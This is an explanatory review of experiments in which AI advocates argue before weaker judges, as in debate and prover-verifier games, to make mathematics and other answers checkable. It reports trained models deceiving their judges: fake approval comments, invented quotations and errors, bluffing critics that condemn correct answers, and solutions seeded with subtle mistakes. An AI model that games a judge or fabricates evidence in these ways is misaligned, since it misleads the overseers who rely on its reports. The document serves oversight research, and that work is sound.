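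As a check, the team trained separate provers only to be sneaky. These also took longer to fool the later judges. When the judge had a hundredth of the prover's compute, every version after the first resisted all of these provers through 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, the provers could still defeat it until the fourth round. The researchers do not claim that the judges could resist every attack.

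The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler. An early solution that the judge rated highly responds to a question about how many glasses of lemonade remain unsold by speculating about the seller's relatives and fate. A later solution calculates what two flatmates will each pay to paint 1,150 square feet when a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. It is orderly, but it gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

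GPT-4's ratings of short portions of the solutions fit this pattern. The average portion became sounder over the rounds, but the worst portion of each solution stayed very poor. Such an argument is mostly accurate but contains one false statement, which is enough to change the answer.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

In the main test with people, 75 paid checkers had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. Kirchner and colleagues removed four whose results were no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements. The checkers saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and nobody told them whether their judgements were right.

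They became slower and less accurate at checking solutions from the prover trained only on correctness, especially for problems it could not reliably solve. They became faster and more accurate over the rounds at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, the helpful prover solved more problems than the original model, and its solutions were as easy to check.

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the training let the model improve at mathematics without making its solutions harder to check. The paper says that the training made text easier for people to evaluate. This is true compared with the early rounds and with the prover trained only on correctness, but the final solutions were no easier to check than the original model's.

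The evidence on deceptive solutions is weaker because it comes from an earlier pilot with ten checkers, who had a minute for each solution. Their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds, which may mean that errors made to fool a small model also fool people. But the checkers saw the rounds in order over about a month, so the decline may have come from tiredness or boredom. Practice would have raised their accuracy, which might have hidden part of a real decline. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the body of the paper, but their abstract reports the decline without this warning.

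The pilot also found no significant change in how well people could check solutions from the prover rewarded only for being convincing. The same flaw affects that result, so it can't show whether rewarding honest and deceptive provers separately is what makes text easier for people to check.

### When the judge is too small or too large

Judges with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute gave similar results. Training became unstable when the judge had only a ten-thousandth. In one problem from that run, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The correct answer is 45. The prover repeatedly wrote that it would introduce "useful concepts" and "useful notations", then concluded that somebody had paid 385 dollars. A judge that cannot follow the arithmetic may reward text that only sounds like an explanation.

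When the judge was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but wrote poor explanations, and the judge did not become harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a judge that resembles it. They tuned the mixture of old and new solutions only for the judge with a thousandth of the prover's compute, so the other sizes may have done worse for that reason.

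Other experiments suggest that equal size is not always a problem. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, used the same 8-billion-parameter model as the starting point for both the judge and a deceptive advocate. There was no honest advocate. The deceiver took a correct step from a worked solution and tried to turn it into an error that the judge would accept:

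| The altered step | Judge accepts it | Judge rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | +1 | 0 |
| Still correct | −1 | −1 |

The judge earned +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Half of the steps it trained on came from the worked solutions and half from current and past versions of the deceiver. Juneja and colleagues report that when the trained judge guided other models through mathematics problems, those models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average than with the best competing judge. The judge assessed single steps instead of whole solutions, which may have made its task easier. The experiment also didn't use the judge to train the models that solved the problems, so it doesn't show whether those models would have learned to exploit the judge.

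*TraceForge* (2026) describes a critic that had to tell real reasoning from a model's imitations. When the critic was smaller than the model, it learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps and gave the model nothing useful to learn from. Using a critic at least as large as the model solved this. But recognising a style of reasoning is a different task from checking mathematics, and Kirchner and colleagues wanted a small judge to stand in for a person who is less capable than the model it judges.

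### Separating the answer from its explanation

Kirchner and colleagues trained one model both to find the answer and to explain it in a way the judge could check. They suggested that splitting these tasks between two models might avoid the loss of accuracy. It would also avoid putting pressure on the reasoning a model uses to solve the problem, because they feared such pressure could teach the model to hide its intentions.

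To test this idea, Kim and Lee first trained a solver, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, solely to answer mathematics problems correctly, and then froze it. They trained a second copy of Llama-2, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work for a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it was given the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

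For each piece of solver's work, the translator wrote four versions in each role. Kim and Lee subtracted the average of the judge's scores for the four and divided by their spread to get a relative score, v′. The faithful translator's reward was then:

| Translation | Solver's answer is correct | Solver's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the answer, above-average score | v′ | −v′ |
| Keeps the answer, average or lower score | −2 | −2 |
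| Changes the answer | −2 | −2 |

The minus sign in the right-hand column is meant to discourage convincing explanations of wrong answers, but it only partly does. Among four scores, none can be more than about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so even the most convincing translation of a wrong answer earns at least −1.7. That is better than the −2 for an unconvincing translation or for correcting the mistake. The translator does best when its version is only slightly more convincing than average.

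On 1,024 new problems, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Its accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver. Kim and Lee's own version of the older method reached 22.3%, and their starting model reached 9.6%.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of separating the two jobs. The translator's prompt included the solver's final answer and told it to end with that answer, so it could preserve accuracy with little more than copying. The older method had to find an answer without working through the problem first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. They also stopped its training after four rounds, versus eight for the translator, because its sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one's scores.

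A translator counts as faithful here if it repeats the solver's answer, even when that answer is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. A faithful translation also need not describe how the solver reached its answer, because the judge only assesses whether the new explanation looks correct.

Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and their sample gives a reason to doubt that they would. The problem is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. By the eighth round, the faithful translator's explanation was much shorter. It calculated 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote almost the same two steps but answered 126. A reader has to supply the missing step to see which answer is right.

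A judge can easily add 42 and 126, but might not be able to fill in a missing step in a harder problem. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that reasoning can be coherent from one step to the next and still leave out something that only a strong model could fill in. A weaker judge therefore may not be able to check an explanation, even if it is short and tidy.

### Where the right answers come from

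All of these methods need known answers to train the judge and to decide which advocate has done its job, whereas debate is meant to work without them. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less useful where correct answers are too hard or expensive to collect.

An easy way to get labelled lies is to insert errors into work known to be correct. Hammond and Adam-Day took working programs, had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug in each, and ran tests to confirm that the programs now failed. The typical change was seven characters long. They then trained GPT-4o provers to discuss the programs with a weaker judge. In the two most successful formats, the judge could question one or two provers over several messages, and its accuracy was around 11% higher than that of a judge trained alone.

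But part of that gain came from a weakness in how the judge trained. It learned only from cases it had judged correctly, and since it began by rejecting most programs, it became even more likely to reject them. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its guesses with the true labels, the judge working alone became much more accurate, while the effect on average accuracy with provers was small and mixed. Using the labels well can therefore provide some of the benefit that might otherwise be credited to the provers.

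Labels can also be wrong. Juneja and colleagues used a program, not people, to check each altered step. The program compared the step's wording, numbers and order of operations with the worked solution, so it could label an unusual but valid step as an error. Kirchner and colleagues checked only the final answer, so training on their labels could reward the helpful prover for flawed reasoning and teach the judge to accept it.

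Another approach is to label smaller questions. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic reads a response and names one requirement that the response probably fails, and an outside checker decides whether it does. The result trains both the critic and the model that wrote the response. This method doesn't need a complete answer key, but it does need a reliable way to check whichever requirement the critic chooses. Debate training can also use labels at a single stage, for example to train a critic before it argues in front of a frozen judge.

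Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained on questions with known answers will stay legible on questions without them, particularly if the training covers many subjects. They did not test this, and they trained on only one set of school mathematics problems. The judge would also need to stay hard to fool on the new questions, where there would be no answer key to reveal which arguments had fooled it.

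## Updating the proposer, the critic or both

Debate training can update the proposer, the critic or both. A fixed critic may have blind spots that the proposer can exploit, but training the critic may make it better at fooling the judge instead of finding mistakes. Kenton and colleagues compared several of these arrangements in their DeepMind experiments.

The team trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The team used half of the problems for training and held out the other half to measure results. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The proposer, Alice, started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

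### The proposer alone

Without a critic, Alice reached a peak accuracy of 72.6% on the held-out problems. After that her accuracy fell, although her reward kept rising.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of right and wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often scores 0.

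Suppose that Alice gets 75 of 100 problems right both early and late in training, but learns to be more convincing (the numbers are made up):

| Stage | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Late | 74 of 75 | 22 of 25 | 0.96 | 0.24 |

Her reward rises by a fifth although her mathematics has not improved. In the real run, the judge's MCC fell steadily.

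Alice's main trick was to write comments in which the judge or a critic seemed to approve her solution. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. She also used authoritative language, skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

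Tricks that fool the judge spread easily because they work on almost any problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on true answers, its reward on new problems lagged well behind its reward on the training problems. The lag was much smaller when they trained with a judge, and the difference between the two methods grew when they used only a fifth of the training data. They attribute this to the judge making similar errors on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to the question. They warn that even a few problems on which the judge can be fooled may therefore have a large effect.

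They also tried to stop the hacking without adding an opponent. In one version, the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and chose the better one, but she learned to exploit this faster than she did the original setup. In another, she had to write her solution in short numbered steps, and her accuracy peaked lower and fell rapidly.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar collapse. An evaluator model answered questions about a generator's solutions, and its answers determined the reward. Late in training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. If a few reliable answers are available, this may be easier than training a critic.

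### Both advocates together

In the main debate experiment, the critic, Bob, wrote one critique of Alice's solution before the judge decided. Both advocates learned, but each update trained one randomly chosen turn, so only about half of the examples taught Alice to solve problems. In a debate with a rebuttal, the share falls to a third.

To keep training stable, Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter. For both reasons, debate took longer to reach its peak accuracy, but the peak was higher and accuracy did not fall afterwards.

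| How the proposer trained | Number of runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, with the judge | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Against a learning critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| On the true answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers. This figure is approximate because it depends on a single run with the true answers.

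Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident. They counted several attempts at the same problem as independent, although attempts at a hard problem tend to fail together, so ten attempts at one problem provide less information than one attempt at each of ten problems. They also pooled the runs in each group, which ignores differences between runs, though they checked that the debate runs varied about as much as the others.

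The stability of the results matters more than the two-point gain. To stop solo training at its peak, a developer would need the true answers to tell when accuracy had started to fall. In debate, the judge's MCC stayed steady for much longer, so stopping at the right time mattered less.

The arguments also changed. Alice had learned to use fake approvals when training alone, but she did not do so here, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Some of his critiques identified steps that Alice had skipped or not justified, and these convinced the judge. Others quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex, and won him some votes but seldom a majority.

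Bob's win rate alone can't show whether the advocates are still learning, because it stays the same if both improve equally. Kenton and colleagues therefore had versions of Alice debate slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice seemed to improve until training was about 40% complete, and Bob until about 25%. After those points, neither made consistent progress, and there was no clear sign that they were cycling through the same strategies. This is consistent with both having stopped changing much in strategy, but the comparison tested each advocate only against opponents from nearby points in training, so a very different strategy that neither had tried might still have won.

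### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. They compared three formats: Alice alone, Alice followed by Bob's critique, and a longer debate in which Alice could also reply to the critique.

Adding the critique made the judge more reliable and Alice more accurate, and adding the rebuttal improved both further. With the rebuttal, Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The weak judge's MCC started lower but declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast the MCC declines may matter more than where it starts. In early trials with the normal judge, a rebuttal brought no benefit because the judge was already reliable enough.

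Bob mostly bluffed, so these gains did not come from more polite or honest critiques. He invented quotations, falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and used bold type and capital letters. His valid criticisms were usually about something she had copied incorrectly. He easily swayed the judge when Alice had no rebuttal. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics when she had one, although she used capital letters and accusations too.

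Kenton and colleagues see this as tentative evidence for longer debates, though they had hoped both advocates would behave better. The rebuttal may have helped by giving the judge a reason to check claims it would otherwise have accepted, but they did not test this explanation.

### A critic that attacks every answer

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent experiment in which the critic did more damage to the judge's verdicts. Its advocates were copies of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and its main judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from MATH, an easier set of competition questions.

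The proposer's answers still improved. With the weak judge, the proposer's accuracy ended up between that of a proposer trained alone and one trained on the true answers. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In the version with four speeches, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps.

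The critic in that version also learned to take advantage of speaking last. It first said the solution seemed correct, then declared it wrong in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, rejections of correct answers increased more slowly, but debate had no clear advantage over training the proposer alone. These results come from a single random seed, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often.

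The critic, like Bob in the DeepMind run, was rewarded only when the judge rejected an answer. Kenton and colleagues point to a difference in the tasks. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, and the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to weaken it. If most answers are right, a critic has few real mistakes to find and must earn most of its reward by misleading the judge. DeepMind's problems were harder, so Bob had more mistakes to find.

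The difficulty of the problems probably doesn't explain everything, because Bob also overwhelmed the judge in early trials, before the team limited the length of his critiques. In the project's blog post, Kenton and colleagues note that Bob has a built-in advantage. Alice has to write a solution that will withstand any critique, while Bob can read it before choosing how to attack it.

### A critic trained on the right answers

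Bob may bluff because he cannot tell whether Alice is right, or because bluffing is the easier way to win. To find out more, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob alone on solutions by a frozen Alice, using the true answers in his reward. They tried two versions:

- In the first, Bob acted as a judge. He earned a reward when his own assessment of the solution was correct.
- In the second, he had to convince the frozen judge of the correct verdict. He earned a reward for getting it to accept a right answer or reject a wrong one.

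Bob learned to recognise right and wrong answers reasonably well, including on new problems, but improved only slowly at convincing the judge of the truth. The rewards in the two versions are not directly comparable, so the size of the difference means little. Still, the experiment shows that recognising a mistake is not enough to make a critic persuasive.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or too resistant to changing its answer. The task is also hard because flawed reasoning can still lead to a right answer. Pointing out a bad step may therefore not settle the question, and the judge may have to work out the correct answer itself. This removes part of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that a judge should only have to check one small step.

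True labels did not make it easy to learn honest persuasion here, although Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky provers used such labels to learn to fool a judge. Bob has even less reason to learn to persuade honestly in ordinary debate training, because he gets no reward for confirming a correct answer.

### Whether the critic needs to learn

A frozen critic would need less compute and could not learn new ways to fool the judge, but researchers disagree about whether it works as well as one that learns. In early DeepMind experiments, debate with a frozen critic did about as well as training the proposer without a critic, or worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the proposer and critic together is essential, but they give no figures for these experiments.

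*RLAC* also reports better results with a critic that learns. A model writing programs levelled off at 92.1% correct with a frozen critic and reached 93.3% with a learning one. The frozen critic kept proposing small variations of the same tests, so the model could avoid failing them by simplifying its programs instead of fixing the bugs. But *RLAC* uses an outside checker that keeps the critic from winning with false accusations, so the result is weaker evidence for debates in which a judge has to spot them.

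Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reported a different result in 2026. It used best-of-N to imitate the effects of training on 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, acted as the judge and gave the probability that each solution was correct. Each problem took more than 50,000 calls to the advocate model and cost about $500.

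The method then calculates which solution a stronger proposer would choose. If it draws n solutions at random from a pool of N, with replacement, and keeps the one the judge scores highest, the chance that it keeps the solution of rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The solution ranked N has the highest score. The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below r. In a pool of 50, the top solution has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw, 18% with ten and 33% with twenty.

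A critic can choose among its critiques in the same way, but it keeps the one that gives the solution the lowest score. The proposer then chooses among solutions by how well they score after these critiques. Arcadia Alignment could therefore strengthen either advocate without changing the other or updating any weights.

On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, which is a sign of judge hacking. Adding an ordinary critic fixed this, but making the critic stronger had no measurable effect on accuracy on the programming problems, puzzles or proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the proofs, and making the rebuttals stronger had essentially no effect.

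A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose the judge scores three solutions after reading three critiques of each (again with made-up numbers):

| Solution | Score after each critique | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Wrong | 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Correct, but one critique is a good bluff | 0.9, 0.8, 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.05 |

An ordinary critic gives each solution its average score, while the strongest possible critic gives each its lowest. Both rank the first solution above the wrong one, so strengthening the critic doesn't change the choice. In the third row, the stronger critic makes the choice worse because its best bluff lowers a correct solution's score below the wrong one's.

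A follow-up analysis posted with the results supports this account. Most of the benefit of extra critiques and rebuttals came from averaging over them, which made the scores less noisy. Picking the most damaging ones added little, except in programming debates with a rebuttal.

The average also hides differences between problems. On five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic helped because it was better at finding an input that made the program fail. On another, it made things worse because even the strongest critic could not find such an input.

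One of the successful critiques led the judge to the right verdict by citing a false number. The program had to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a network with N arms of length M, starting from the centre. For two arms of length one, the proposed formula gives 6. In a weak critique, the critic agreed with that number, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic said the true value was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true value is 5, so the formula and the stronger critique are both wrong. The first step reaches the end of one arm, and getting from there to the end of the other takes four more steps on average.

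Arcadia Alignment does not claim to show that training the critic is useless. Its estimates rely on fewer critiques as the critic gets stronger, which makes them noisier, so it could have missed a small benefit. The proposer was also already close to its maximum possible accuracy on some tasks.

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

| | DeepMind | *RLAC* | Arcadia Alignment |
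|---|---|---|---|
| How the proposer improves | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Choosing among up to 20 draws |
| Task | Competition mathematics | Programs | Programs, puzzles and formal proofs |
| Who assesses the critique | A frozen judge | An outside checker | A frozen judge |
| How a frozen critic compares | No better than having no critic | Slightly worse than a learning critic | About as good as an optimised critic |

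Whether a frozen critic is enough may depend mostly on how much the proposer is optimised against it. In a long reinforcement-learning run, a proposer can discover what a frozen critic overlooks and exploit it on every problem. With best-of-N, nothing the proposer finds on one problem carries over to the next. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic may become useful only once the proposer has started to exploit the ordinary one. A frozen critic could then be enough for light optimisation but fail in longer training.

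The strength of the frozen critic matters too. Arcadia Alignment's critic was the same model as its proposer and stronger than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that a critic helps only if it recognises correct answers better than the judge does alone. DeepMind's frozen critics may not have met that condition, since their judge could already solve two-thirds of the problems. The tasks may also have mattered, because a single failing input can prove that a program is wrong, while an error in a competition solution may be harder to demonstrate.

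Shared weights are another possible explanation. In the DeepMind run, practice at finding mistakes also trained the model that wrote the solutions, so it might have made Alice better at mathematics or more careful. A frozen critic cannot have this effect. Kenton and colleagues point out that the two roles might also interfere with each other's learning.

Whether the judge reasons before giving its verdict is a less likely cause. Arcadia Alignment's judge normally answered with a single word, while DeepMind's reasoned first. But the results for the critic barely changed when Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason about the programming problems and averaged eight verdicts.

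A fair test would train the same proposer for the same number of steps, once against a frozen copy of the critic and once against a learning copy, with separate weights for proposer and critic. Training would also have to change the learning critic's behavior, which updating its weights does not guarantee. Guan and Hou updated both advocates, but their prover behaved much as a frozen one would have.

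### Evidence that survives an opponent

*Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024), an older study, measured how an opponent affects the evidence. Sukovic and Radanovic trained small neural networks to argue about treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each patient's record contained 44 facts, such as heart rate and blood pressure. The advocates could only choose which of these facts to show the judge, up to six in total, so all the evidence was true.

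The judge, another small network, picked between the treatment a doctor had given and one chosen at random. It counted as right when it picked the doctor's treatment. Given six random facts, it was right 65% of the time.

Sukovic and Radanovic trained one advocate alone, to find the facts that best supported a given treatment. They trained others against an opponent, using two schedules. In self-play, the advocate argued against a frozen copy of itself, which they replaced with a newer copy every 100,000 steps. In the other, the advocate and its opponent had separate weights, and the opponent trained for 100,000 steps each time the advocate had trained for 4,000.

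When each advocate chose all six facts in support of the doctor's treatment, the judge's accuracy rose to nearly 90%, whether or not the advocate had trained with an opponent. Training with an opponent made a difference only in a harder test, in which Sukovic and Radanovic froze each advocate and trained a new opponent to defeat it. The advocate and this opponent then each showed the judge three facts.

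| How the advocate trained | Judge's accuracy without an opponent | Judge's accuracy against the new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Nearly 90% | 38% |
| Against an opponent, on either schedule | Nearly 90% | About 85% |

The advocate trained alone had learned to choose facts that were convincing only until somebody added to them. With the new opponent present, the judge did worse than chance. The solo advocate had to show its three facts before the opponent showed any, but this order does not explain the result, because when a solo advocate took turns with its opponent, the results were even worse.

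Giving the opponent far more training than the advocate had no clear benefit over self-play. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator more often in their protocol, which is a different game. Choosing from 44 facts is also much simpler than arguing in words.

The test could be useful for language models. It resembles Buhl and colleagues' proposal to freeze one advocate and keep training the other, and it revealed a weakness that did not show in the judge's accuracy. The study is good evidence that training against an opponent can lead an advocate to select facts that hold up when the judge gets more information. But it doesn't show whether an opponent discourages false statements, because the advocates could not make any. The doctor's choice is also only a proxy for the best treatment.

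### Better answers from misleading arguments

When advocates can lie, the proposer may improve while the critic's arguments stay misleading. In another experiment with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. Alice soon stopped following her instruction during training, because solving the problem was the easier way to win. Bob continued to invent errors, and the judge often believed him. Alice's peak accuracy was still roughly the same as in debates without these instructions.

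This is possible because training compares Alice's attempts with one another. Suppose that 80% of her attempts at a problem are right, and that the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Bob then learns a bluff that lowers these rates to 40% and 10%. The share of correct verdicts falls from 82% to 50%, no better than a coin toss, but the judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Under the rule that subtracts the average reward, a right answer's expected score goes from +0.08 to +0.06, and a wrong answer's from −0.32 to −0.24. Alice therefore continues to learn, from a training signal about three-quarters as strong as before.

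Bob's critiques don't have to be honest to improve Alice's answers, but they must leave right answers with a better chance of winning than wrong ones. A bluff that works equally well against every answer removes that advantage, as happened in DeepMind's early trials.

A proposer's rising accuracy is not evidence that the critic has become more truthful or that a reader could rely on the transcript. To test either claim, researchers would have to check the critiques themselves, including those that led to the right verdict.

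## Rules and instructions meant to keep advocates honest

Researchers have tried to make advocates argue more honestly by writing instructions into their prompts, having a program check what they write, and adding penalties to the reward. An instruction works only to the extent that the model tends to follow instructions, and training can change that tendency. A program applies its check to whatever the advocate writes. A penalty lowers the reward for a behaviour, so training discourages it.

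### Telling the critic to be honest

In three of DeepMind's four main debate runs, the prompt described Bob, the critic, as an "Honest Broker" whose "primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost". If Alice's solution was wrong, he was to explain the one error that changed the answer. If it was right, he was to say that he had found no material flaws. The prompt also described misleading the judge as a failure of his role.

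In the fourth run, Kenton and colleagues gave Bob a prompt that matched his reward, asking him for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. If he could find no error, he was to tell the judge which part to examine most closely, without calling the solution correct. Late in training, Bob attacked solutions and quibbled over wording in the same way under both prompts.

Bob saw the Honest Broker prompt every time, but his reward didn't depend on whether he followed it. The prompt and the reward agreed when Alice was wrong, because exposing a real error also won votes. They conflicted when she was right, which at her peak was on about three-quarters of the problems. Suppose Bob writes four critiques of a correct solution. Three confirm it, and he earns 0 for each because the judge gives Alice all eight votes. The fourth complains that the problem doesn't say whether x is a real number,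 and wins one vote, for a reward of 0.125. The average reward is about 0.03, so the training update makes the complaint more likely and the confirmations less likely.

Some of the prompts' wording, meant to keep the advocates honest, reappeared in their false arguments. Both prompts asked for a "single, outcome-changing error", and Bob used that phrase to introduce his false objection in the geometric-sequence debate. Alice's prompt said that her reasoning had to be exceptionally legible and robust for her to win. Late in training without a critic, she had learned to claim these qualities, and her wrong solution to the typing problem included the remark that "my reasoning has to be exceptionally legible (done) and robust (done)".

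Kenton and colleagues compared the two prompts using only one run with the second prompt and a partly automated reading of transcripts. They do not report how often Bob confirmed correct solutions under each prompt. They could have missed a small difference, but they would probably have noticed if a prompt had kept Bob honest.

Instructions to the judge can have more effect, because the judge's verdict determines the reward. DeepMind's judge had to reject any solution that relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, since Alice might cite results that do not exist. If the judge applies this rule, Alice loses votes for inventing a theorem, and training discourages her from doing so. But a judge may fail to apply its instructions. The prompt also included an instruction to ignore persuasive language, and Bob still swayed the weakened judge with bluffs in bold type and capital letters.

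The judge's prompt also warned that Bob had instructions to find flaws even in correct solutions. The Honest Broker prompt gave him no such instruction, but the warning described fairly well what he learned to do from the reward.

### Telling advocates to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also tested the reverse case. They told Alice to solve each problem in her private reasoning and then hide one subtle mistake in the visible solution, so that the final answer was wrong.

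Alice was bad at this at first. One problem asked for the smallest positive integer n such that n, its square root, its cube root and so on up to its eighth root are all different after rounding down. Her working found no solution in any of the cases she tried, and she then gave the answer 1024 without explanation. The judge noticed the gap and ruled against her. The correct answer is 4096, since with 1024 the seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2. In another solution she wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

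Alice stopped following the instruction during training, probably because a wrong answer earns a reward only if it fools the judge, while a right answer usually wins anyway.

This made her more accurate, but not necessarily more honest. When Alice trained alone with the weakened judge, she unlearned the instruction in about 20% of the training steps. She then started learning to fool the judge, as she had in the run without the instruction.

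Training did not correct a critic given similar instructions. In one experiment with the weakened judge, Bob was instructed to defend Alice's wrong answers and invent flaws in her right ones. The reward discouraged the first behavior, because Bob received nothing when the judge accepted an answer, but encouraged the second. Early in training, he was vague, missed obvious errors and conceded to faulty mathematics. Later he invented errors instead. He had no incentive to stop, because a false accusation earned the same reward as a true one that won as many votes.

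A judge that recognised the fabrications might have changed this, but Kenton and colleagues tested the misleading Bob only with the weakened judge. They also consider prompted misbehaviour a fairly mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct.

### Quotations that a program can check

When the advocates can read a text and the judge cannot, an advocate could invent a passage. In the experiments on QuALITY stories, a program guards against this in four steps:

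1. The prompt tells the advocates to put each quotation between special tags.
2. The program looks for the quoted words in the story. In the version that Khan and colleagues used, it first removes punctuation and capital letters from both, and then requires an exact match.
3. It marks each quotation as verified or unverified.
4. The judge reads the marked arguments, with an instruction to trust only verified quotations. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, the judge's prompt added that words in ordinary quotation marks count as unverified.

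Khan and colleagues also showed the marks to the advocates in later rounds, so an opponent could point out a failed quotation. They told advocates in the prompt that repeating a quotation brought no advantage, and that they should mention when the other side offered no quotations.

An advocate can still invent a passage, but the program makes the invention visible, and the judge then has to disregard it. To see what the program can and cannot detect, suppose a story contains the sentence "Nobody believes that Oren sold the map," spoken by a character called Mara.

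| Quotation in the argument | Mark | Is it fair to the story? |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody believes that Oren sold the map" | Verified | Yes |
| "Nobody thinks that Oren sold the map" | Unverified | Yes, apart from one word |
| "Mara sold the map" | Unverified | No |
| "Oren sold the map" | Verified | No |

The check catches the invented sentence in the third row but passes the one in the last row, which reverses what Mara said. It also rejects the quotation in the second row for a harmless slip. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an equally strict program, which marked a quotation as unverified even if the model had made an innocent mistake. Removing punctuation creates another problem, because a character's question can then pass as a statement. Matching text also cannot test the conclusion an advocate draws from a genuine quotation, which is where the trained advocates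 in the New York University experiment went wrong.

The Anthropic project set no limit on how much an advocate could quote. Its author would have added a penalty if either side had started quoting much more of the passage, but neither did. A limit would have been harder to do without in longer debates. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman, who worked on the project at New York University and Anthropic, pointed out that if a debate about a story goes on long enough, the advocates end up quoting all of it. The judge can then read the story and ignore the arguments.

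Bowman argued that rewarding advocates for winning should not simply teach them to make things up, because of the demand for evidence. On other tasks the evidence might be a link to a scientific paper, or code that the judge can run. He also wanted judges to stay at 50% unless an advocate had made a complete case, even if that advocate had clearly argued better. Since the reward depends on the judge's confidence, a verdict of 50% gives neither side anything, so an advocate who wants to win has to supply the evidence. This depends on careful judges. In a trial where people played all the roles, students who judged debates for several hours a week over several months still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6 or 7% of the questions.

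Evidence takes more work to check when it doesn't come from a fixed text. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) prompted advocates to mark their evidence and give the web address of its source. The address protects against invented evidence only if the judge or a program opens the page and finds the evidence there.

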